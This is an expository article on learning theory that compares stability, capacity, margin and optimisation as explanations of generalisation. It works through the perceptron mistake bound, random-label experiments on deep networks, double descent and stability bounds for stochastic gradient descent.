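# Stability, capacity, margin and optimisation: four explanations of generalisation in learning theory, and how far each applies to deep networks

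## What generalisation means, and one proof that contains all four explanations

A machine learning model generalises when it does nearly as well on new examples as on its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from a few thousand messages that people have sorted by hand, and then has to sort new mail. If it gets 99% of the training messages and 98% of the new ones right, it generalises well, but if it gets only 60% of the new ones right, it has mostly memorised the training messages. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that tries to explain why models generalise or fail to and, where it can, to guarantee in advance that they will.

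Learning theory offers four main explanations of generalisation. The first is algorithmic stability, which means that changing any single training example hardly changes the result of training, so the result cannot depend too heavily on the particular examples used. The second is capacity. If the class of models is too limited to fit arbitrary data, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. The third is margin, since the data may fall into classes with a wide gap between them. The fourth is optimisation, where the training algorithm itself leads to solutions that work on new data. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a graduate textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), presents the four together. They lead to much the same guarantee for simple linear models, but researchers still disagree about which of them explains generalisation in deep neural networks.

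All four already appear in one short proof about the perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s. The proof needs a few definitions.

### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

A training sample S is a list of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and each y is its correct label. A model is a function f that turns an input into a prediction. A loss function puts a number on how bad a prediction is; the simplest, the zero-one loss, equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss on a new example (X, Y) from the same source as the training data:

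R(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

The empirical risk is the average loss on the training sample:

R_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With the zero-one loss, the risk R(f) is the error rate on new examples, and the empirical risk R_S(f) is the error rate on the training examples. The generalisation gap is the difference, R(f) − R_S(f), so risk equals empirical risk plus gap, an identity that Hardt and Recht think is worth keeping in mind. Training reduces the empirical risk, and the gap is the rest of the risk. A small gap alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives the same answer to every input has almost no gap and is almost always useless.

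We can compute the empirical risk from the sample, but computing the risk would take complete knowledge of the source, which nobody has. Engineers instead estimate the risk by testing the finished model on labelled examples held back from training. This works for measuring the gap between the two risks, but it doesn't explain why the gap is that size or what would make it larger.

Training error is a good guide to the risk of a model fixed before anyone looked at the data, because the empirical risk is then an average of n independent trials, and such averages settle near their expected value. But training picks a model *because* it fits the sample. Suppose there are twenty images with two possible labels, and a million rules that each label images by tossing a coin. A given rule gets all twenty right with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so more likely than not at least one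 rule gets them all right. If we choose that rule, its empirical risk is zero while its risk is still one half, because images used to select a rule are no longer a fair test of it. Deep networks can go wrong in the same way on a far larger scale. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained them to zero error on random labels, with test error no better than chance.

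A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The entries of the matrices and vectors are the network's weights, and training means finding values for them that make the empirical risk small. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It picks a training example or a small batch at random and moves the weights w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss there most quickly:

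w ← w − η · ∇loss

η is the step size and ∇loss is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The algorithm then picks another example and repeats the update, usually for many passes through the data.

The definition of risk assumed that new examples come from "the same source". In standard theory, this means that training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution (the independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., assumption). This is a strong assumption. Hardt and Recht suggest trying to imagine a random sample of spoken English sentences, and they warn that models which generalise well in this narrow sense can fail dramatically after small changes in their environment. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, go further and argue that nobody can verify the assumption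 even in principle. It therefore matters how much of a proof depends on it, and in the perceptron's case only one step does.

### The perceptron bound

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron in 1957 as a machine that sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes. It holds a vector of weights w and labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. The vector w defines a flat boundary through the origin, with one class on each side.

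The algorithm starts from w = 0 and goes through the examples in order. If the current w gets an example wrong, meaning that y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0, the algorithm replaces w by w + yx; otherwise it leaves w unchanged. It repeats this pass through the examples until it completes one without a mistake. The final w then fits the training data exactly, which learning theorists call interpolation. Each update raises y⟨w, x⟩ by the squared length of x, which helps with the current example but may make w get others wrong, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

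Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that it does end if two conditions hold. First, every input has length at most D. Second, some boundary separates the classes with margin γ, meaning that there is a vector u of length 1 such that y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example. Every point then lies on its correct side of the boundary, at least γ away from it. Under these conditions, the perceptron makes at most D²/γ² mistakes in total, regardless of the order of the examples or the number of passes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, gives the proof in a few lines, by bounding the length of w from above and below.

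From above, w cannot grow fast. At a mistake,

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y⟨w, x⟩ + ‖x‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + D²

because the middle term is zero or negative whenever w gets the example wrong. After m mistakes, therefore, ‖w‖ ≤ √m · D.

From below, w has to grow in the direction of u. At a mistake,

⟨u, w + yx⟩ = ⟨u, w⟩ + y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ ⟨u, w⟩ + γ

so after m mistakes ⟨u, w⟩ ≥ mγ. Since u has length 1, the length of w is at least ⟨u, w⟩, and hence at least mγ.

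Combining these inequalities gives mγ ≤ √m · D, which rearranges to m ≤ D²/γ². The number of input dimensions does not appear in this bound.

Hardt and Recht prove a slightly different version, in which the perceptron also updates on "margin mistakes", where ⟨w, x⟩ has the right sign but y⟨w, x⟩ is below 1. The middle term can then be as large as 2, so the bound becomes (2 + D²)/γ². This variant is SGD with step size 1 on the hinge loss, max(1 − y⟨w, x⟩, 0), so the perceptron is an early case of the method used to train today's networks.

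So far the argument covers only the training examples. Hardt and Recht extend it to new data with an argument from a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and suspect that this second argument is about a decade older than the book. Add one new example to the n training examples, and assume that the two conditions hold for the whole source. Run the perceptron on all n + 1 points until it completes a clean pass. At most D²/γ² of the points trigger an update.

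Now suppose we delete a point that never triggered an update and run the algorithm again from the start. Since w never changed at that point, the new run makes the same updates in the same order and ends at the same w. This w classifies the deleted point correctly, because the last pass of the original run made no mistakes on any of the n + 1 points. So the perceptron can get a left-out point wrong only if that point triggered an update in the original run, and at most D²/γ² points did. Averaged over all n + 1 choices of the point to leave out, the error is at most D²/γ² divided by n + 1.

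Here, and only here, the proof uses the i.i.d. assumption. If all n + 1 examples are independent draws from one distribution, it makes no difference which of them plays the part of the new example. The chance of an error on a new example therefore equals the expected leave-one-out error, and

P(error on a new example) ≤ D² / (γ²(n + 1))

If D = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the perceptron makes at most 1/0.01 = 100 mistakes, however many times it goes through the data, and the expected error on a new example is at most 100/10,001, just under 1%. For margin mistakes, the limit is 300 and the bound is about 3%, but this bound covers the chance that the new example is either misclassified or too close to the boundary. With only 99 training examples, the first bound rises to 100/100, or 100%. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because it holds for any model.

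The 1% is an average over possible training samples, and the error could be higher with an unlucky sample. How much higher was an open question from 1974 until *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a perceptron run until it completes a clean pass has error at most a constant times (D²/γ² + log(1/δ))/n. Up to the constant, no learning algorithm can guarantee a lower error. Earlier results of this strength covered only altered versions of the algorithm, such as one that stores every intermediate w and chooses among them using held-out data.

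The inequality about left-out points, by contrast, needs no probability. It holds for any n + 1 points that meet the two conditions, even if an adversary picked them. Raginsky and Recht prove the corresponding result for the support vector machine, which picks the separator with the largest margin. For any separable data, the average hinge loss on left-out points is at most D²/(γ²n). They propose treating learning theory in general this way, starting with the geometry and adding the statistical assumption at the end. If the source of the data then changes, the bound on mistakes still holds, and only the inference from left-out points to new ones fails. This order makes it clear which step depends on the assumption, though it doesn't make the assumption any more likely to be true. They note that some arguments need probability from the start, including some uniform convergence bounds (guarantees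 that hold for every model in a class at once).

### Where the four explanations enter

Hardt and Recht look back over this proof and find each of their four elements in it.

The proof uses stability in the deletion step. In the worked example, at least 9,901 of the 10,001 points could each be deleted on their own without changing the final w.

The margin is γ. Halving it to 0.05 raises the bound on the number of mistakes from 100 to 400 and the bound on the error from 1% to 4%.

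Capacity is harder to see because the proof never counts models, but it enters through the size of the weights. Let v be u rescaled so that the closest point has y⟨v, x⟩ = 1. If γ is the largest margin that the data allow, v has length 1/γ and the bound becomes D²‖v‖². The bound then depends on how large the weights must be to achieve y⟨v, x⟩ ≥ 1 at every data point. Small weights can meet this condition for only a limited range of labellings, however many weights there are.

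Optimisation enters the proof through the number of updates. The proof follows one algorithm from one starting point, and the resulting w is a sum of at most 100 signed inputs. This argument gives no guarantee for another separator of the same data found by other means.

The perceptron is a convenient example because the same number, D²/γ² = 100, bounds both the number of updates and the number of points that matter, and is also the squared size of the separator and the inverse square of the margin (for inputs of length at most 1). But the example can't show which of the four is basic, because none of them can change much while the others stay fixed. In a deep network, the four no longer change together. When a network trains on a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, every example affects the weights at least slightly. The network's margin also means little without a chosen way to measure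 the size of weights spread over many layers.

### Why the gap shrinks as 1/√n or as 1/n

Hardt and Recht also derive guarantees for linear models from stability, capacity and optimisation separately. Apart from constants and logarithms, these guarantees are D/(γ√n), the square root of the perceptron's bound. In the worked example, that is 10% instead of 1%. The difference has a general cause, which can be explained using a single model chosen before seeing the data.

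Such a model errs on each example with some probability p, so its empirical risk is the average of n biased coin tosses. That average typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as 1/√n for a fixed p. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any p, the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

When p is close to zero, however, the numerator shrinks as well. Suppose a model makes no errors on n examples. If its risk were above ε, the probability of this would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). So, with confidence 1 − δ, its risk is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 1.2 percentage points, while the zero-error bound limits the risk to 0.03%. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples at the slow rate of 1/√n, and twice as many at the fast rate of 1/n.

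A trained model is not fixed in advance, so neither calculation applies to it directly. The same two rates reappear all the same, with some measure of complexity in the numerator. For linear separators in high dimension, Hanneke and Kontorovich give them as 1/(γ²n) when the data are separable and the square root of that when they are not. (Here and in what follows, inputs have length at most 1.)

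Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, found a single formula that covers both cases and everything in between. Let p now stand for the share of training points that a separator gets wrong or leaves within γ of its boundary. Leaving out constants and the terms in δ, the risk exceeds p by at most

√( p · ln(e/p) / (γ²n) ) + ln(eγ²n) / (γ²n)

When p is above zero, the square-root term dominates for large n and the excess falls as 1/√n. When p = 0, that term vanishes and the excess falls as 1/n, apart from the logarithm. The formula matches a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020, so only its constants can be improved. The logarithm appears because the guarantee covers every separator in the model class at once, and in the worked example it makes the bound about 5.6 times larger. The perceptron's own bound has no such factor,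 because it uses knowledge of the algorithm and covers only the separator that the algorithm finds.

### The four-way division and deep networks

The individual theories are much older than their grouping into four explanations. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the stability argument, but Hardt and Recht note that they must have abandoned it by the 1970s in favour of a theory of capacity. Zhang and colleagues list uniform convergence, margin theory and algorithmic stability among the existing theories and add that their value is still disputed. Hardt and Recht's textbook treats the training algorithm as an equally important explanation.

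Hardt and Recht judge it plausible that deep networks have elements of all four. They add that the evidence is less clear-cut than for linear models, and that researchers still debate what governs generalisation in overparameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than training examples. This cautious judgement leaves open how much each element contributes, and whether a network could lose any of them and still generalise.

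## The facts about deep networks that an explanation has to fit

Experiments on real networks constrain all four explanations. The best known of these experiments is the random-label one mentioned above, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues first reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

### Networks that fit random labels

They used two standard collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 larger ones in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and so apply the same small filters all over an image. They also trained plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each of these networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or at least 24 for every training image. On ImageNet they trained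 the full-sized Inception V3.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" trained networks first on the true data and then on corrupted copies. Some copies had each label replaced, with probability p, by a class drawn at random, and others had every label replaced this way. In further copies the images were damaged instead, by shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way, shuffling each image differently, or replacing each image with random noise.

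When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, training accuracy was between 99.3% and 100%, while test accuracy was about 10%, which is what guessing gives with ten classes. On ImageNet, Inception V3 learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly. The researchers had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they suspected that some tuning would have raised the 95.2% to 100%.

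Zhang et al. had expected training on random labels to fail or slow down greatly, since the labels had no relationship to the images. Training took longer by only a small constant factor, at most about four on their plot for CIFAR-10. Networks began to fit pure noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

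On the partly corrupted copies, the networks fitted all the training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, at every level of corruption. The test error rose steadily towards 90% as p went to 1. So a network can memorise thousands of wrong labels and still learn whatever pattern remains in the others.

A short construction shows why networks of this size have room for any labelling. Take n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. Choose a direction a in which the numbers ⟨a, xᵢ⟩ all differ, and number the inputs from the smallest to the largest. Then place thresholds between them, so that b₁ < ⟨a, x₁⟩ < b₂ < ⟨a, x₂⟩ and so on, and consider the network

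f(x) = Σ wⱼ · max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

Input x₁ exceeds only the first threshold, so w₁ alone determines f(x₁), and we can set it to produce the right label. Input x₂ exceeds the first two, so we can set w₂ to correct f(x₂) without disturbing f(x₁). Continuing in this way, we can fit all n labels, whatever they are, with 2n + d weights. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in the experiment, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the networks tested. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiment SGD found such weights without difficulty.

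### What the random labels rule out

Two runs of the small Inception network without regularisation use the same architecture, number of weights, algorithm, settings and images, and differ only in their labels. The generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. A quantity with the same value in both runs cannot explain why one network generalises and the other doesn't. It cannot give a useful guarantee either, because a bound based on it that holds for any labels must be at least about 90 points in both runs.

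This rules out the number of weights as an explanation, along with any capacity measure that depends only on which labellings the architecture can produce. It also rules out uniform stability, which is a worst case over all datasets, including randomly labelled ones. Training accuracy is ruled out too, because it is 100% in both runs. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new data.

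The simplest version of the optimisation explanation also fails. Theorists have put much effort into proving that SGD drives the training loss of large networks to zero. SGD also does this on random labels, so Hardt and Recht conclude that such a proof might have no bearing on generalisation.

If SGD could reach only a small part of what the architecture can express, and that part were the same for all labels, the networks would have failed to fit random ones. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude that deep networks do not have a simple model class even in terms of *effective* capacity, which counts only what SGD can reach. They also stress that the experiment contradicts no theorem. The classical theory guarantees a small gap when the model class is simple, but it doesn't imply that a rich class must generalise badly. A rich class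 may do well on the kinds of data that occur in practice.

An explanation can still use any quantity that can differ between the two runs because it depends on the data or the trained weights. Examples are the size of the trained weights, the margin, and algorithmic stability measured on the actual dataset rather than the worst possible one. But a difference between the runs is only weak evidence that a quantity explains generalisation, since the number of steps needed to fit the data also differs, as would many other quantities with no bearing on generalisation.

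Networks trained on random labels do more than memorise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then trained further on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the networks had learned properties of the images, and sometimes hurt it, because their later layers had become too specialised.

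### Training without regularisation

The traditional remedy for having too many weights is regularisation, meaning any change to training that favours simpler models. Weight decay does this by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of each image, such as random crops. If these remedies were the reason why networks generalise, then removing them should ruin test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed them. Their test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

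| Network | Weights | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither | Neither, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
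| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

Training accuracy was above 99% in every case. Turning off both regularisers lowered Inception's test accuracy by only about three points, so its generalisation depends little on them.

Regularisation is not sufficient either. With weight decay, Inception and the three-layer network still fitted all the random labels. With random crops, Inception fitted 99.93% of them after longer training. AlexNet was an exception. With weight decay, it fitted the true labels but failed to converge on random ones. Weight decay may limit what training can reach in that network, though the failure could also be due only to difficulty in optimisation.

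Unregularised training generalised less well on ImageNet. Test accuracy fell from 77.84% with all regularisers to 59.80% with none, while training accuracy with none was 99.53%. The unregularised network still did far better on test images than guessing, which gets 0.1%, but the gap of about 40 points between its training and test accuracy is large. Data augmentation alone raised test accuracy to 72.95%.

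The table also shows a difference between architectures that has attracted less attention. The network with three hidden layers has slightly more weights than Inception and fits the training data just as well, but its gap is 48 points, compared with Inception's 14. Both networks overfit in the textbook sense, and architecture is responsible for most of the difference between their gaps. An account of why networks generalise at all is incomplete unless it also explains this difference.

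### Double descent

Textbooks used to draw risk as a U-shaped function of model size. Risk first falls, because a larger model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because the model begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models. They found that risk peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U.

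Their clearest case used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer stayed fixed at random values. The test error peaked at 10,000 random features, one per image, where the model was no better than guessing. They saw a similar curve when they trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits, with the peak at about 40,000 weights (the number of images times the number of classes), or roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved similarly.

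The peak arises because a model at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, and fitting every noisy label distorts the function it learns. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training can find one with smaller weights, as it provably does for linear models. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 random features, the weights had a rescaled length of about 695. With 4,000 features, the length was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother.

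Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same pattern in modern architectures. They trained transformers on translation and convolutional networks, including ResNets of varying width, on images. To locate the peak, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches roughly zero training error. They hypothesised that a larger model or longer training helps when this number is well below or well above n, and may hurt when it is close to n.

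This definition depends on the training time and the labels as well as the architecture, and it led to two further findings. A large network trained on partly wrong labels can get better, then worse, then better again as training goes on. More data can also make a model worse, because it moves the threshold towards larger models. Some transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000.

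In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the peak appeared reliably when they had corrupted some of the labels. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, three of their four set-ups showed no peak as the networks grew. Clean labels did produce a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in translation. No set-up with clean labels showed a peak as training continued. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, with one exception on CIFAR-100. Hardt and Recht also note that practitioners often see a single descent over the whole range of model sizes, and sometimes several bumps.

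### How far these facts hold for current networks

Hardt and Recht report results similar to the 2016 findings on fitting random labels for most, if not all, overparameterised architectures proposed by 2021. Double descent is less clearly a feature of current practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. They suggest that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping and SGD itself, removes it. Under the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, double descent would also be absent from a model that never comes close to zero training error, because such a model never reaches the threshold. This would normally be true of a language model that sees each text only once.

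The number of weights may also be the wrong measure of a network's complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses on given inputs. On CIFAR-10, the number used on the training data kept rising with network size, but the number used on test data fell as networks grew past the interpolation threshold.

Theorists understand the double descent curve well for linear regression and similar models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the curve in these models is largely due to variance, meaning how much the trained model changes from one training sample to another. Variance rises sharply near the threshold and can shrink again beyond it, which connects double descent to algorithmic stability. For deep networks, there is still no complete theory, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through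 the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

### Four tests for an explanation

Hardt and Recht leave open what a successful theory of generalisation should do, but they think even a qualitative theory could be useful if it led to better algorithms. Even so, the experiments suggest four tests for each explanation.

1. It should tell true labels from random ones. The quantity it relies on has to come out differently for the two Inception runs, and in the right direction.

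2. It should be non-vacuous. Inception without regularisation gets about 14% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, and guessing gets 90% wrong. A guarantee that allows an error of 95% is true but explains nothing.

3. It should improve with more data. The gap of a network that interpolates noisy labels cannot shrink to zero, however. If even the best possible model errs on a share q of new examples, the network's risk is at least q while its empirical risk is zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues call bounds on the gap vacuous in this situation, which seems too harsh: when q is 10%, a guarantee of 11% would be very informative. The bound should then approach q.

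4. It should not worsen merely because the network is larger. Larger networks usually do at least as well as smaller ones, so a bound that grows with every added weight has the trend backwards. Near the interpolation threshold a larger network really can be worse, and there a good explanation would predict the peak.

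## Stability: how sensitivity to one example sets the generalisation gap

Unlike a perceptron, a deep network is affected by most of its training examples, so a theory of stability has to measure how much difference one example makes.

### Average stability is the gap

Let S be a training sample of n examples Z₁, …, Zₙ, where each Zᵢ is an input together with its label. Draw n more examples Z′₁, …, Z′ₙ from the same source, and write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample that has Z′ᵢ in place of Zᵢ. A learning algorithm A turns the sample S into a model A(S). The average stability of A is

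Δ(A) = E[ (1/n) · Σ ( loss(A(S), Z′ᵢ) − loss(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), Z′ᵢ) ) ]

Both losses are on the same example, Z′ᵢ. The model A(S) has never seen it, and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) has trained on it. Average stability is therefore the amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that example. (Despite the name, a high value means that the algorithm is unstable.)

This number equals the expected generalisation gap, and the proof takes two steps. Since Z′ᵢ is new to A(S), the expected value of the first loss is the expected risk of A(S). For the second loss, note that Z′ᵢ plays the same part in S⁽ⁱ⁾ as Zᵢ plays in S. All the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging the two names changes no expected value:

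E[ loss(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), Z′ᵢ) ] = E[ loss(A(S), Zᵢ) ]

Averaged over i, the right-hand side is the expected empirical risk. Subtracting gives

Δ(A) = E[ R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ]

The proof assumes only that the examples are i.i.d., so the identity holds for deep networks as well as linear models. For the unregularised Inception network with true labels, training on an image raises the chance of predicting its label correctly from about 86% to 100%, so average stability is about 0.14. With random labels, the chance rises from 10% to 100%, so average stability is about 0.9.

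Average stability therefore differs between true and random labels, but only because it equals the generalisation gap. To explain generalisation, we need a reason why the algorithm is stable that we can establish without measuring the gap.

### Uniform stability

In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced a stricter notion that is easier to prove things about. The uniform stability of A is

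Δ_sup(A) = sup | loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S′), z) |

where "sup" means the largest possible value, over all pairs of samples S and S′ of size n that differ in one example, and over all test examples z. If the algorithm makes random choices, we average over them before taking the largest value. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the expected gap is at most Δ_sup(A). A proof of uniform stability needs no knowledge of the source of the data.

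The standard example is an algorithm that finds the weights ŵ_S with the lowest empirical risk, for a loss that meets two conditions:

- The loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Lr.
- The loss is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola (μ/2)‖w‖². At a distance r from its lowest point, it is then at least μr²/2 above its minimum.

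Under these conditions,

Δ_sup ≤ 4L² / (μn)

To see why, let r be the distance between ŵ_S and ŵ_S′, the weights that minimise R_S and R_S′ for two samples differing in one example. By strong convexity, R_S is at least μr²/2 higher at ŵ_S′ than at ŵ_S. But R_S and R_S′ share all but one of their n terms, and ŵ_S′ minimises R_S′, so moving from ŵ_S to ŵ_S′ can raise R_S only through the two examples that are not shared. Each contributes at most Lr/n, so μr²/2 ≤ 2Lr/n, which gives r ≤ 4L/(μn). The loss on any example therefore differs between the two sets of weights by at most Lr ≤ 4L²/(μn).

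With L = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.008. It doesn't depend on the number of weights.

The usual losses for linear models are convex but not strongly convex. The hinge loss, for example, is flat wherever the model is right by a wide enough margin. Adding weight decay, (μ/2)‖w‖², to a convex loss makes it μ-strongly convex. A larger μ makes the algorithm more stable but worsens the fit. For inputs of length at most D and a separator with margin γ, a μ of the order of γD/√n balances the two effects and gives the D/(γ√n) guarantee stated earlier for linear models.

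### Stochastic gradient descent on convex losses

Engineers train networks with SGD, which usually stops before it minimises the loss. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, therefore analysed SGD step by step. They compared two runs on samples S and S′ that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and, at each step, use the example at the same position in their respective samples.

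Suppose the loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth. β-smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most βr when the weights move a distance r. Suppose also that no step size η_t exceeds 2/β.

At a typical step, with probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. On a convex loss, such a step never drives them further apart. In one dimension this is easy to see: the slope is larger for the weight further to the right, so that weight takes a bigger step to the left, and the limit on the step size prevents it from overshooting. With probability 1/n the runs use different examples. Each then moves by at most η_tL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2η_tL. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2η_tL/n per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

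Δ_sup ≤ (2L²/n) · Σ η_t

With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and n = 50,000, one pass through the data takes 50,000 steps, so the step sizes add up to 500 and the bound is 0.02. After ten passes the bound is 0.2. After fifty it is 1, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

The size of the dataset cancels out of this calculation, since each pass adds 2L²η whatever n is. More data helps only if the step size shrinks as n grows. Hardt and colleagues work out a suitable step size by balancing two errors, because further steps lower the empirical risk but make the runs less stable. For the average of the weights over T steps, the expected risk then exceeds the lowest possible empirical risk by at most

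(BL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T)

where B is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The second factor is √3 after one pass and falls towards √2 as training continues, so on convex problems extra passes do no harm if the steps are small enough. When the loss is strongly convex as well, steps on shared examples pull the runs together, and the bound is 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts.

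### What breaks without convexity

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so two runs on either side of a ridge can move apart even when they use the same example. Smoothness guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + βη. If βη = 0.01, the bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, over 1,000 steps, and by a factor of more than 10²¹⁶ over one pass through 50,000 examples.

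Over many steps the factor is roughly e raised to the power β · Σ η_t. To keep it from growing exponentially with the number of steps T, the sum of the step sizes must grow no faster than the logarithm of T, which means step sizes of the form c/t at step t. Hardt and colleagues combine such steps with the observation that SGD usually takes a while to reach the one example in which the samples differ. Until then the two runs are identical, and afterwards the steps are already small. For losses between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, they obtain

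Δ_sup ≲ T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

If βc = 1, the bound is √T/n, which stays small over many passes. If βc = 10, the bound tends to zero only when T grows more slowly than n^1.1, which for n = 50,000 is about three passes, ignoring constants. Gradient descent on the full dataset has no such delay, because every step uses every example, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for it on non-convex losses.

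The same analysis shows why some common techniques help. Weight decay offsets part of β. Dropout, which zeroes part of each update at random, and clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, both reduce the effective L.

Steps of c/t shrink so quickly that training nearly stops. The first 1,000 steps add up to about 7.5c, and the next 49,000 add only 3.9c. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 learned faster and reached better test accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

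### Following only the direction of the weights

Ma and colleagues prove a stability bound that allows step sizes of order 1/√t. It covers homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by c^H when all their weights are multiplied by a positive number c. Examples are a ReLU network with H layers and no bias terms, and a deeper network that rescales the weights of all but its last H layers to a fixed length. In such a network, the class that scores highest depends only on the direction v = w/‖w‖ of the weight vector w, so it is enough to show that the direction is stable.

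The proof translates each step of SGD into a step of the direction. With a loss that is itself homogeneous, the gradient is proportional to ‖w‖^(H−1). A step of size η therefore turns the direction as much as a step of size

η̃ = η · ‖w‖^(H−2)

would if the weights had length 1. Ma and colleagues use the loss max(−yŷ, 0), where ŷ is the network's output and y is the label, +1 or −1. Shrinking the weights lowers this loss, so every update on a misclassified example tends to shorten w. If the training loss, measured at length 1, stays above some fixed level, and η̃ falls as 1/t, then ‖w‖ falls at least as fast as 1/√t. For H = 3, the actual step is η = η̃/‖w‖, which is of order (1/t)/(1/√t) = 1/√t or larger. The weights take fairly large steps while their direction takes steps of order 1/t, and the earlier argument applies to the direction.

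The result is narrower than this summary suggests. The step size has to depend on the current length of the weights, so the theorem does not quite cover a fixed schedule of 1/√t, although in a test on a three-layer network, steps of 1/(t‖w‖) led to about the same training accuracy as steps of 1/√t. Even in the best case, the bound tends to zero only if the number of passes grows more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 15 for 50,000 examples, again leaving out constants. For ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, the theorem covers more than one pass only if the effect of these jumps vanishes as n grows.

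The assumption about the training loss is even more restrictive. Ma and colleagues assume that the labels are noisy, so that even the best weights of length 1 have some positive risk, and that the training loss never falls below half of that risk. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a network whose training loss falls below that level has a generalisation gap of at least half the best risk. But the assumption excludes every network that interpolates its training data, so the theorem relaxes the condition on the step size without covering the networks whose generalisation is hardest to explain.

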